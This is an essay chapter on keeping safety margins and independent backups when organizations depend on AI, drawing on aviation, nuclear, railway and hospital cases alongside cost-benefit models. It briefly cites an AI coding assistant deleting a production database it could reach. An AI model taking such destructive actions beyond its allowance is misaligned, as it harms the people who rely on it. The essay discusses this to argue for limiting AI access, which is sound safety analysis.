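Each increase depended on how often engines of that type shut down in flight. For 120 minutes, the limit was about 5 shutdowns per 100,000 engine hours across the world fleet, and the manufacturer had to show that planned fixes would bring the rate down to 2. For 180 minutes, the rate had to be down to 2 already. For most flights beyond that, the FAA (2007) set the limit at 1. An airline also normally needed a year's experience with the plane before flying 120-minute routes, and another year at 120 minutes before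 moving to 180.

We can estimate how often both engines would fail independently. Let r be the number of shutdowns per engine hour and T the length of the diversion in hours. Either engine can fail first, which happens 2r times per flight hour, and the other then fails during the diversion with probability rT. The rate of double failures per flight hour is therefore

2r × rT = 2r²T

| Diversion time | Shutdowns per 100,000 engine hours | Independent double failures per billion flight hours |
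|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5 | 10 |
| 3 hours | 2 | 2.4 |
| 5 hours | 1 | 1.0 |

The double-failure rate is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the engine shutdown rate. Halving the shutdown rate could therefore justify a diversion four times as long at the same risk. The FAA was stricter than that, so the calculated risk fell at each step even as planes flew farther from land.

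Airlines therefore used only part of their reliability gain to fly farther from airports. Engines with 5 shutdowns per 100,000 hours, flown within an hour of an airport, would have 5 independent double failures per billion flight hours. With 1 shutdown per 100,000 hours, the figure would be 0.2 within an hour of an airport and 0.6 within three hours. The airlines' offset would be about 0.08, compared with about 10 for the county's deep cuts by the same measure.

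The thresholds could work because single shutdowns are common enough to count and rarely do much harm. The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine hours of experience, enough for about five shutdowns at the 180-minute limit. Defense Daily calculated that at the lower rate of 1 per 100,000 hours, a twin-engine plane would lose an engine about once in 6,200 eight-hour flights. By the rule of three, demonstrating the double-failure rate directly would take more than a billion flight hours without a double failure.

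The FAA also added protections for the diversion itself. Planes needed at least three independent generators, and fire suppression in the cargo hold had to last 15 minutes longer than the longest permitted diversion. Airlines had to limit identical maintenance work on both engines, so that one mechanic's mistake would be less likely to disable both.

Long twin-engine flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. Engines might have improved anyway, but the rules gave manufacturers and airlines a commercial reason to improve them by allowing planes with better engines to fly shorter routes. The usual pressure to cut costs therefore partly encouraged safety.

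### Air Transat 236

On August 24, 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 with 306 people on board lost power in both engines over the Atlantic on its way from Toronto to Lisbon. The Portuguese investigators' report, *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (GPIAA, 2004), traced the accident to an engine change a week earlier. The replacement engine had an older configuration than the airline's mechanics were used to. The mechanics fitted a new fuel tube next to an old hydraulic line, and the two pressed together until the fuel tube broke.

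Automation then helped to hide the leak by moving fuel forward from the plane's tail tank into the right wing. That fuel leaked out too, and the transfer delayed the first message to the pilots by about 15 minutes. When they noticed that the right wing held less fuel than the left, they treated it as an ordinary imbalance and, working from memory, opened a valve between the two sides, which sent fuel from the good tanks to the leaking engine. GPIAA found that the plane would have reached the Azores with fuel left if the crew had followed the fuel-leak checklist once they recognized the loss, but nobody had trained them for a leak.

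The right engine stopped at 6:13 and the left at 6:26, when the plane was 65 nautical miles from Lajes airport in the Azores. The captain glided the plane for 19 minutes and landed. Eighteen people were injured in the evacuation, two of them seriously, and nobody died.

The figure of 2.4 per billion doesn't cover this kind of accident, because it was calculated as if the engines fail independently. At that rate, 1,000 eight-hour flights a day would produce one double failure in about 140 years. If 6 shutdowns in 100,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, double failures from a shared cause would be as frequent as independent ones. With the thresholds limiting the failures that engineers could count, most of the remaining risk probably came from failures they couldn't count.

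Limiting the distance to an airport also protected against more than engine failure. After the crew noticed the imbalance, they had 53 minutes of engine power and a 19-minute glide. Air Transat was allowed to fly up to 150 minutes from an airport, which would have been too far to reach. More engines might not have helped, because a leak that empties the tanks stops all of them. Fires, medical emergencies and loss of cabin pressure can also force any plane to land. A Boeing analysis cited by the FAA found that 33 of the 73 cases of cabin pressure loss in cruise between 1980 and 2000 were on planes with more than two engines. Reliable engines are therefore a good reason to relax the distance limit for engine failures, but they don't reduce the need for a nearby airport in these other emergencies.

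Canada's regulator could restore the margin immediately. It suspended Air Transat's permission to fly its twin-engine A330s on routes far from airports. Two weeks after the accident, it limited all the airline's planes to routes within 90 minutes of an airport and kept the A330 suspension in place. It also ordered training on fuel management and asked Canadian airlines to inspect their other A330s for the same fault.

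### Halving the vertical distance

Planes above 29,000 feet used to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically because pressure altimeters are less accurate at high altitude. Halving that distance would let more planes fly at the altitudes where they burn the least fuel. The FAA's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* reports that an international panel studied how planes performed under the old standard before concluding in 1988 that 1,000 feet was technically feasible. *Reduced Vertical Separation Minima (RVSM)*, an aviation safety reference article, describes how regions introduced the change one by one from 1997 onward, and how planes without the approved equipment must still stay 2,000 feet apart.

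Regional agencies estimate the collision risk every year, usually against a target of no more than 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. For Indonesian airspace in 2025, AAMA's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Jakarta and Ujung Pandang Flight Information Regions* (2026) attributes 0.147 per billion to technical errors and 2.03 to operational errors, such as a plane flying at a level the controllers didn't expect. The total was well below the target, but about 93% of it came from operational errors, which a study of height-keeping wouldn't measure.

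The figure is worse over the North Atlantic. The *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, puts the vertical collision risk there at 22.0 per billion flight hours, more than four times the target, though down from 33.1 the year before. The most common cause of risky events was missed, late or incomplete coordination between control centers. No accident occurred, but this is weak evidence of safety. With 2.39 million flight hours a year, a risk of 22.0 means about one fatal accident every 19 years, so the chance of having none in any single year would be 95%.

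The missed target shows that monitoring can continue for years without restoring the margin. It doesn't show that halving the separation was a mistake. If a plane is at another plane's assigned altitude because two centers misunderstood each other, it makes little difference whether the next level is 1,000 or 2,000 feet away, and the wider standard would squeeze the same traffic into fewer levels. ICAO is responding with guidance and safety promotion. It will also revise its risk model from 2026, partly to reduce the influence of unusually long errors. Two such events made up 44% of the 2025 risk estimate, but even without them the vertical risk would have been 12.4, well above the target of 5. The model does need updating, because controllers can now see planes over the ocean much better than before. But a new model that brings the estimate below 5 wouldn't by itself make anyone safer. Publishing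 the old calculation alongside it for a few years would show how much the risk had changed.

Aviation has also put some margin back. Satellite navigation keeps planes so precisely on their routes that one at the wrong altitude is likely to be directly in line with another. Pilots over the North Atlantic therefore fly either on the center of the route or one or two miles to the right of it, ideally choosing at random. Two planes going the same way on the same route are then in line only a third of the time, which helps even if nobody notices the altitude error. The offset has almost no drawbacks, but some airlines don't use it as intended. One flew 99.9% of its flights a mile to the right, which put nearly all of its own planes back in line.

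Researchers are already considering reducing the vertical separation between planes to 500 feet. In *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025) found that planes measuring height by satellite could in theory meet the technical risk target "by a small margin". They listed jamming and false satellite signals among the remaining obstacles. A jammer could affect many planes at once. The calculation also leaves out operational errors, which already account for most of the risk.

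### One pilot awake

Manufacturers and airlines would also like to reduce cockpit crews on long flights. *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) describes the main proposal, in which two pilots handle the critical phases and one flies the cruise while the other sleeps. This would save the salaries of the extra pilots that long flights now carry so that crew members can take turns resting. The cruise is also the quietest part of the flight, when the second pilot's contribution is hardest to see.

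In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that with current cockpits an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Its concerns included a pilot becoming incapacitated or drowsy, the loss of cross-checks, and grogginess after waking. The crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes to save the plane, and a sleeping pilot would have had to wake, reach the seat and understand the problem in that time.

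EASA found that the case for reduced crews was unproven, not that they would cause more accidents, and it left room for new cockpit technology. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that the agency had already moved its decision back from 2027. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further, arguing that automation can't make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members have jobs at stake, but EASA's finding about current cockpits independently supports its argument.

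Engines differ from second pilots partly because engine failures are easier to count. Each engine shutdown leaves a record, and manufacturers can add up these records across the world fleet. When a second pilot points out a wrong altitude and the first corrects it, there may be no record. Airlines would have to log these corrections for years, while both pilots are still awake in the cockpit, to find out how much safety the second one adds in cruise. The county has the same problem with call-takers who quietly correct its AI dispatcher.

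### Why the successful cuts held

The twin-engine rules and the halving of vertical separation both began with measurements made under the old margins. Regulators then cut the margins in steps, kept measuring, and retained the power to withdraw permission. An Air Transat flight still came close to disaster under such a system, so these precautions reduce the risk of a bad cut but don't eliminate it. There is also no matched group of cuts made without these precautions, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

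Cutting margins in steps seems to be the most replaceable precaution. The FAA approved the Boeing 777 for long flights without the usual service experience. Instead, Boeing had to show that the design avoided the known faults of earlier planes, and put the plane through rigorous ground and flight tests. That worked for a machine whose failures engineers had studied for decades. AI developers have a much shorter list of known faults to design against, so an organization that relies on their systems has more reason to cut margins gradually.

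Measurement was possible only because failures were frequent enough to count and the remaining margin made them survivable. An emergency center can collect similar data only while it has enough staff to handle the AI's small failures. After it cuts those staff, callers bear the consequences of each failure it learns about.

The FAA also approved particular combinations of airplane and engine, with a list of required parts and procedures, so that each reliability record applied only to the system that had produced it. Air Transat's mechanics caused the leak by mixing parts from two versions of one engine. A comparable rule for AI would allow only a smaller cut in margins for each new version of a model until that version had built up its own record.

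Restoring a margin after cutting it is probably the hardest part of aviation's example to copy. Air Transat could move its planes onto safer routes within days because it only had to change the routes, and the airports were still there. Even in aviation, diversion airports can be lost. The FAA noted that the US military had abandoned long-standing ones at Adak and Wake Island while traffic over remote regions was growing. A county that has let sixteen call-takers go is in a similar position. If it finds that the remaining four aren't enough, it has to recruit and train replacements, and until they are ready it must rely on the AI dispatcher it no longer trusts.

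## Defenses that work without the AI

A county can't repair its AI dispatcher when the software stops. Slater-Robins (2026) points out in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that companies now depend on AI components they can't restore themselves. Until the vendor fixes the fault, callers have only the protections that work without the AI. Nuclear and chemical engineers have studied such protections for decades because electric pumps stop working in a blackout.

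### What a defense needs at the moment of failure

*Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), published by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, sorts protections by what they need to work. A protection counts as passive if it needs no outside power, force or signal. In category A nothing moves, as with a wall or the metal casing around nuclear fuel. In category B a fluid moves by itself, as when hot water rises and cooler water sinks. Category C adds moving parts, such as a relief valve that pressure pushes open. Category D allows an outside signal, but not one from a person, to start the process, which must then run on gravity or stored energy.

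The AI examples in this table are analogies, since the IAEA had only physical equipment in mind.

| Needed when the AI fails | Industrial example | IAEA category | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wall, distance | A | An agent that has no password for the payroll system |
| Gravity, heat or pressure | Relief valve | B or C | A prepaid account that runs out |
| A trigger and stored energy | Battery-powered valve that releases water | D | A switch that sends calls to human desks when the AI stops responding |
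| A trained person | Water spray turned on by hand | Not passive | Call-takers who dispatch by hand |

*Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018), a report by the European nuclear regulators' association WENRA, calls this definition "quite flexible". Category D is the doubtful one, because something still has to detect the failure. The switch in the table would work well in an outage, but it would never operate if the AI kept answering calls while misjudging strokes. Phone lines that bypass the AI would help in both cases.

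The IAEA also warned that passive systems aren't necessarily reliable. A pipe can crack even if water flows through it without a pump, and an active system often allows finer control during an accident. A passive design removes one group of causes of failure, such as a power cut or an operator who doesn't act.

### What you don't have can't leak

Engineers can sometimes remove the hazard itself. According to AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, led the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz to this idea, and he gave a lecture on it in 1978 called "What You Don't Have Can't Leak". In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz used fire to explain how removing a hazard differs from passive protection. A plant that contains nothing flammable needs neither water sprays nor insulation to protect it from fire. A water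 spray is active protection, because someone or something has to turn it on. Insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can take it off and not put it back.

The chemical that escaped at Bhopal in 1984 was an intermediate, made in one step of the process and used up in a later one. Storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used it as fast as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of about a hundred tons from a tank (Chemical Processing, *Fast Facts Podcast*). In a process that reacts glycerine with acid, engineers cut the mixture's time in the reactor from 120 minutes to 2. The reactor then held so little that a blast wall of reasonable size could protect the operator (Nuclear Engineering International).

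Removing the tank is consistent with the advice to keep spare stock, because that advice concerns stock that protects people, such as five days of insulin in a pharmacy. A tank of poison next to a town only endangers them. Without a buffer between the steps, however, a stoppage in one soon stops the next, so the plant accepts more disruption in exchange for a much smaller catastrophe.

An AI agent's access is like a chemical plant's stock of dangerous material, because reducing it limits the harm an accident can do. Replit's coding assistant could delete a production database because it had access to one. If it had worked on a copy, the same mistake would have taken an afternoon to fix. A company can likewise give a customer-service agent access to one customer's account for the length of one conversation, instead of permanent access to all of them. The company then doesn't have to predict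 what the agent might do wrong with the other accounts. Kletz called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas", and this one can't remove the main hazard of an AI dispatcher, which has to be able to send ambulances.

### Therac-25

When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, it replaced many of the usual physical safeguards with software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

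The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a metal target, and a filter then spread out and weakened the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. The great danger was that the strong beam might come on with the turntable in the wrong position and reach the patient unweakened.

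On the older Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this, and the computer only made the machine more convenient to use. AECL decided not to duplicate all of that hardware on the Therac-25. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing parts from earlier models. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors but estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion.

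In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, then went back and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a bug could make it miss a correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while other settings stayed as they were for X-rays. When she turned on the beam, it overwhelmed the sensor, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading that was much too low. Harmless error messages were common on these machines, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads and may have received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later.

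AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into service, and within three weeks the same operator's quick typing triggered the bug again, and that patient died too. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until Hager could type fast enough to trigger the fault at will. Beginners hadn't triggered it because they typed slowly.

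The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with an overdose rate as high as 1 in 167 patients.

After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at a radiation therapy school in Chicago found the same bug in the school's Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students started using it, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The students were editing the settings in unusual ways, which triggered the bug, and hardware interlocks kept the beam from turning on each time. The interlocks protected patients, but they also made a lethal software fault look like a minor electrical problem. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25, which didn't have those interlocks.

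AECL had already had a chance to restore a safeguard after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, when a consultant recommended a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. AECL blamed a faulty switch, changed the switch design, and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim as their reason for not suspecting the machine when a patient developed strange burns. In 1987 a different bug injured another patient there. The software skipped a check whenever a counter was zero, which happened on every 256th pass.

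The final repairs included a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration said the agency couldn't be certain that all the software faults were gone, but was confident that the added hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe. An interlock can justify such confidence because it only has to detect the dangerous result, not every cause of it.

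Leveson and Turner blamed the Therac-25 accidents not only on missing interlocks but also on poor software engineering and AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries. Modern hardware backups may also be less independent of software than they look. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson observed that software often controls the backups that remain.

An organization that puts a hard limit around an AI should record every time the limit stops something and find out why. If a payment system blocks an AI agent's transfers three times a week, those blocks are the best evidence of what the agent would do without the limit. Without that record, a manager may see only that no bad payment has ever gone out and conclude that the limit is unnecessary.

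### Cooling a reactor without pumps

Passive nuclear cooling has the best test results of any defense of this kind. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 6% of full power, and most water-cooled reactors need pumps to remove it. On April 3, 1986, engineers at the American research reactor EBR-II disabled the automatic shutdown at full power and cut electricity to the main coolant pumps. In a separate test the same day, they stopped the reactor from shedding its heat. Both times the core expanded as it warmed, which slowed the nuclear reaction until it died down. *Results and implications of the EBR-II inherent safety demonstration tests* reports no damage. The team had installed special equipment to stop the reactor at any moment but didn't need it (Argonne National Laboratory).

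Chinese engineers did something similar in 2023 at a commercial plant, the HTR-PM, whose two reactors hold their fuel in graphite balls. They cut the power to the cooling systems, and each reactor cooled down by itself. According to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, this was the first such demonstration on a commercial scale. The design works because the core produces only about a thirtieth as much power per cubic meter as an ordinary reactor's. The plant's electricity costs about 20% more, although some of that may be because the plant is the first of its kind.

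*The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by the German safety organization GRS, notes that the tests showed passive cooling but not passive shutdown, because the control rods went in as usual. Japanese researchers have since shown both in a smaller research reactor of a related type, whose fuel stayed below its limit of 1,600 °C without control rods or forced cooling (JAEA). Air or water leaking into the core would be a different accident. GRS considers both possible, but serious air leaks relatively unlikely.

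A design can also be passive for a limited time. Westinghouse says its AP1000 reactor can go 72 hours without outside power or operators, after which people have to supply more water. The IAEA calls this a grace period. Similarly, a water utility that stores three days of treated water has a three-day grace period if its AI fails.

The Unit 1 reactor at Fukushima Daiichi also had passive cooling, which failed when the tsunami struck in March 2011. Steam was supposed to rise into tubes inside a tank of water, condense and flow back down by gravity. A condenser of this kind typically holds enough water for about eight hours, according to the American Nuclear Society. But its pipes had isolation valves that would shut automatically if a pipe broke, to keep radioactive steam from escaping. The valves were also designed to shut when control power was lost (Modern Power Systems). The flood knocked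 out the power, and the Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the valves closed almost completely and the condenser stopped working. TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that water no longer covered the core by 5:46 p.m. Operators reopened two valves after some battery power returned at 6:18, but it was too late. Japan's government investigators later found that none of the operators on duty had ever actually used the condenser before the accident.

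Closing the valves was the right response to a broken pipe but the wrong response to a blackout. The IAEA had written twenty years earlier that "fail-safe" is meaningful only for a specified kind of failure. Anyone who describes an AI system as fail-safe should therefore be able to say which kind of failure they mean.

### Brakes that apply themselves

In the nineteenth century, railways learned to design for a loss of power. In 1889, near Armagh in Ireland, a crew divided an overloaded train on a hill. The brakes held only while they had a vacuum, so they released on the rear carriages. These rolled back into the following train, and about 80 people died. Parliament then required automatic brakes on passenger trains. In the common air-brake design, pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, and each car carries its own tank of compressed air. If the train breaks apart, the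 pressure drops and the stored air applies the brakes on every car.

Stored air leaks away, however. In July 2013 a parked oil train above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, was held mainly by its locomotives' air brakes because the engineer had set too few handbrakes. When firefighters shut down the running engine after a fire, they also stopped the compressor. The air pressure then fell, but too slowly to trigger the automatic brakes on the tank cars. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

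Stopping can be the dangerous response to a failure. In November 2000, a fire on a funicular train in a tunnel at Kaprun, Austria, killed 155 people. The fire burned through the train's hydraulic lines, and the loss of pressure stopped the train, as designed, but also kept the driver from opening the doors.

The robotaxis that blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco were a smaller version of this problem. Parking off the road without remote help would be a better default, but a car can only do that if its onboard equipment works. When it doesn't, stopping in the lane may be the least bad choice, and firefighters need a way to move the car by hand.

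The right default also depends on the job. If an AI that approves loans stops, applicants can wait until Monday. An emergency center can't safely pause, and automatically switching its calls to four overloaded people would only leave callers waiting for a person instead of the AI.

### Cash, cards and radio beacons

Swedes use cash for only about one shop purchase in ten. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, worked with banks and retailers on a plan to make it possible by July 1, 2026 to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during network outages of up to seven days. The card's chip checks the PIN, the shop's terminal stores the payment, and the bank collects the money when the connection returns. The terminal can't check the customer's balance while offline, so someone has to bear the loss if the customer doesn't have the money, and a cap on each payment limits that loss.

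The Swedish authorities also advise households to keep some cash. Cash works without a network, but only if the shop can still process sales. In July 2021 ransomware reached the supermarket chain Coop through a supplier and disabled its tills rather than the payment network. About 800 stores closed, and customers with cash were no better off than those with cards.

Aviation has a good example of how to shrink a backup deliberately. Satellite navigation has made most of the older radio beacons on the ground unnecessary on ordinary days, and the FAA planned to retire about a third of them. It worked out how many it would need if satellite navigation failed, and chose which to keep so that a plane that lost its signal over the contiguous United States could still reach an airport within 100 nautical miles and land using ground equipment.

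The airport at Tartu, Estonia, had no suitable approach that worked without satellite signals when interference with them became common in the region. Two Finnair flights turned back in April 2024, and the airline suspended the route for about a month while the airport set one up. Helsinki was close enough for the planes to return, so this was only a disruption. Setting up the approach beforehand would have taken the same work and avoided the suspension.

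### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals have procedures for working on paper when their computers fail, and ransomware attacks have tested those procedures many times. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) matched attacks on American hospitals with records from Medicare, the public insurance for older people. The attacked hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The paper estimates that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

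It made sense to study patients who had already been admitted, because hospitals turn some people away after an attack and those who still arrive may be sicker than usual. But the estimate is based on a small number of deaths, and the attacks may have taken down laboratory results, scans and drug records together for days or weeks. Losing only an AI tool for reading scans would probably do much less harm. The study is better evidence of what happens when staff suddenly lose systems they use for everything. In that situation, most care continued, but measurably more patients died.

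The harm also reached hospitals that had not been attacked. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego while a neighboring hospital group was recovering from a ransomware attack. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. A county that plans to send its calls to its neighbors should therefore ask how many they could take.

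Some hospital fallbacks work without computers. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that ran blood tests for several large London hospitals, and the hospitals could no longer match blood to patients at the normal speed. They used more type O blood, which is safe for most people without matching, but stocks were limited and the health service had to appeal for donors. One of the hospital trusts later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

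### Limits on what an AI can do

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent issue refunds. On an ordinary night it pays out about $4,000 an hour, and no refund can exceed $200. Then an update makes it approve every request at the $200 maximum. Word spreads, and the agent handles 1,000 requests an hour for 12 hours before anybody notices.

| Limits in place | Most it can lose overnight |
|---|---|
| $200 per refund | $2,400,000 |
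| Also $8,000 per hour | $96,000 |
| Also an account that holds only $50,000 | $50,000 |

Like the railway stopping rule, these limits work without an estimate of how often failures happen. The account balance caps the loss no matter how long the fault goes unnoticed, provided that no automatic process refills the account. The drawback is that honest customers have to wait when the retailer really does owe more than $8,000 an hour, such as after a product recall.

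A limit on what the AI can do has to be somewhere the AI can't change it. An instruction telling the agent never to refund more than $200 fails when the agent does. A rule in separate payment software is better, and paying refunds from a bank account with little money in it is better still.

Compartments limit how many people a fault can reach. If a vendor with 100 counties sends each update to five of them a week before the rest, a bad ranking of stroke symptoms affects only those five, unless it goes unnoticed for the whole week and reaches the others too. Staggered updates don't contain an outage if all the counties rely on the same servers, and a week can be too long to wait for an urgent security fix.

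Such limits work best where harm adds up, as financial losses do. In emergency dispatch, a single wrong decision can kill someone, and a cap on wrong decisions per hour would still allow some, so the county needs protection within each call, such as the fixed rule for callers who report that someone isn't breathing.

### Checking that a backup is separate

Most of the failed backups described so far were in working order, but they depended on something that had also failed, or nobody used them in time. Before relying on a backup, an organization can check what the backup might share with the system it is meant to replace.

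| Does it share... | A case where it did, or could |
|---|---|
| Power? | The condenser valves at Fukushima closed in the same blackout that stopped the pumps |
| Network? | The FAA's backup communications ran on the network that failed in November 2026 |
| Model? | A second AI dispatcher built on the same language model would misjudge the same calls |
| Supplier? | Several London hospitals sent their blood tests to one company |
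| Staff? | The county's four call-takers would have to check the AI's past decisions and answer new calls at once |
| Decision time? | In the 2014 emergency-call outage, the hub in Miami was ready, but it took hours for anyone to switch to it |

Some shared parts are hard to see. Many mobile phone networks take their timing from navigation satellites, so a phone may be a poor backup for a lost satellite signal. A backup with a yes in the table can still be useful. Four call-takers who share the AI's phone lines can help when only the software fails, but the county shouldn't count on them when the lines are down.

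It also matters when the backup last carried a full load, because a standby system can break without anyone noticing while it is not in use. Suppose it breaks on average once every five years, and each test finds the fault and leads to an immediate repair. The backup is then out of order about 0.8% of the time with monthly tests and about 9% with yearly tests. If nobody tests it for ten years, there is an 86% chance that it is broken by then.

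These figures hold only if the test reveals the fault. Switching to the backup at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday will reveal a disconnected cable, but not that four people are too few for a Friday evening. The San Francisco hotline for first responders worked until dispatchers needed it 31 times in one day. Netflix looks for faults under normal demand by running a program that randomly shuts down its own servers during working hours, when customers are watching and engineers are at their desks. Unlike a video service, an emergency center can't tolerate occasional interruptions.

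The county could instead start with recorded calls. Its four call-takers would work through a past Friday evening's calls by hand, at the pace they originally came in, while other staff handled the real callers. If the queue kept growing, the county would learn that its fallback was too small without harming anyone. It could then turn off the AI for live calls on a quiet night, with extra staff in the room and the software ready to resume.

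That last precaution matters because drills can cause accidents. Three weeks after the EBR-II tests, operators at Chernobyl ran a safety test to see whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. Like the American team, they had disabled some of the safety systems. But in the American test, the reaction slowed as the reactor warmed up, and the team had installed a separate way to stop it. The Chernobyl reactor was unstable at low power, and when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods at first increased the reaction.

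## How much margin to keep and who pays for it

A backup costs money every year, including years when nobody needs it. An organization can compare that cost with the harm the backup would prevent, but the comparison depends on how often the AI fails badly, which nobody knows well.

### A break-even probability

Suppose a company uses AI to process its orders, and a long AI failure would cause $100 million in losses. Keeping a team that can do the work by hand would cost $2 million a year and cut the loss to $20 million. That saves $80 million per failure, so on average the team pays for itself if the yearly chance of a long failure is above 2/80, or 2.5%.

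After consulting experts, the company gives 80% weight to a yearly probability of 0.5% and 20% weight to 15%. If it used only the more likely figure, it would disband the team, which would save just $400,000 a year on average. But the weighted average is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.4%

At 3.4% the team saves $2.72 million a year, so the company should keep it.

Uncertainty is a reason to keep margin here because an estimate of 0.5% can be too high by at most half a percentage point but too low by many points. It can also be a reason to cut. With 80% weight on 3% and 20% on 0.1%, the average is 2.42%, and the team no longer pays for itself. A company that couldn't survive a $100 million loss would still have reason to keep the team.

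The company could also pay to find out which estimate is right. Keeping the team costs $2.68 million a year on average, including the losses it can't prevent. If the company knew the true probability, it would keep the team only if that probability were 15%, and its average cost would fall to $1.4 million. An investigation that settled the question would therefore be worth up to $1.28 million for each year its answer stayed valid.

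The company can also choose a smaller team. Suppose half the team costs $1 million and cuts the loss from a failure to $50 million. The first million then saves $50 million per failure, so it is worth spending if the probability of failure is above 2%. The second million saves only another $30 million, so it is worth spending only if the probability is above 3.3%. At 3.4%, the full team is barely worth choosing over half the team.

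Each year without a long failure is evidence for the lower estimate, and the best size of the team changes as the weights shift.

| Years without a long failure | Average estimate per year | Team that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40% | Full |
| 1 | 3.05% | Half |
| 3 | 2.46% | Half |
| 5 | 1.98% | None |
| 10 | 1.21% | None |

So a careful company might cut its team in steps, as aviation regulators cut their margins. If the true probability of a failure is 15% a year, there is still a 44% chance that five years pass without one and the company then disbands a team it needs. The estimated probability should fall more slowly than in the table if the vendor keeps replacing the model. Since a team is harder to rebuild than to disband, the company should probably wait somewhat longer than the table suggests.

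### When other people bear the loss

Now suppose that the company bears only a quarter of the loss the team prevents, and its customers and their customers bear the rest. The team then saves the company $20 million per failure instead of $80 million, so the company's break-even probability is 10%. At 3.4%, the company would be paying $2 million a year to save itself an average of $680,000. It drops the team, and everyone else loses an average of $2.04 million a year. The company hasn't misjudged the risk, so better information about the AI would change its decision only if the probability turned out to be above 10%.

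Customers or taxpayers could pay the difference. If they contributed $1.32 million a year, the company would break even on the team, and they would still save more than they paid.

A court could instead make the company pay for all the harm it causes, which works if the company can afford it. A company with only $30 million can't lose more than that, so a team that cuts the damage from $100 million to $20 million saves the company $10 million. Its break-even probability is then 20%, higher than when it bore a quarter of the loss. Compulsory insurance could help, because a fair premium would be $3.4 million without the team and $680,000 with it. But the insurer would have to check that the team could really do the work, and it would need enough money to pay many customers at once if they all used the same AI and it failed.

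A regulator could also require the team. That is easier to enforce, but it would impose the same cost on companies whose AI failures harm nobody else.

### Supply networks near a cliff

The gap between private and public interest can be much larger when companies depend on one another. In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) modeled an economy in which each company needs several specialized inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each. Each supply relationship works with probability x and can fail because of, for example, a strike or a late shipment. A company can produce only if, for each input, at least one of its suppliers can produce and deliver it.

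Let r be the share of companies that can produce, n the number of possible suppliers of each input, and m the number of inputs. A given supplier delivers with probability xr, so in a long supply chain

r = (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m

With two inputs and two possible suppliers of each, the equation gives:

| Chance that a supply relationship works | Companies able to produce |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% |
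| 85% | 86% |
| 84% | None |

Production falls gradually and then collapses at about 84.4%. The collapse happens because a company that needs several inputs stops when it lacks any one of them, and its customers then lack an input too. If each company needed only one input, production would decline smoothly to zero.

A company that pays to make its supply relationships more reliable also makes its customers more reliable, but it gets none of that benefit. Elliott and colleagues found that, across a range of costs and profits, companies invest just enough to leave the network on the edge of collapse, where a planner acting for everyone would never leave it. The network copes well with separate failures because each company has invested to protect itself against them. But a small shock that weakens every relationship at once, such as tighter credit, can make it collapse. A bad update to an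 AI ordering system used by thousands of companies might have the same effect.

This result is theoretical and doesn't show how many real networks are near the edge. Companies that hold stock or can switch to standard parts would have more time to adapt. In the forest with many owners, each owner's firebreaks protected its own trees, but here much of the benefit of a reliable supplier goes to other companies.

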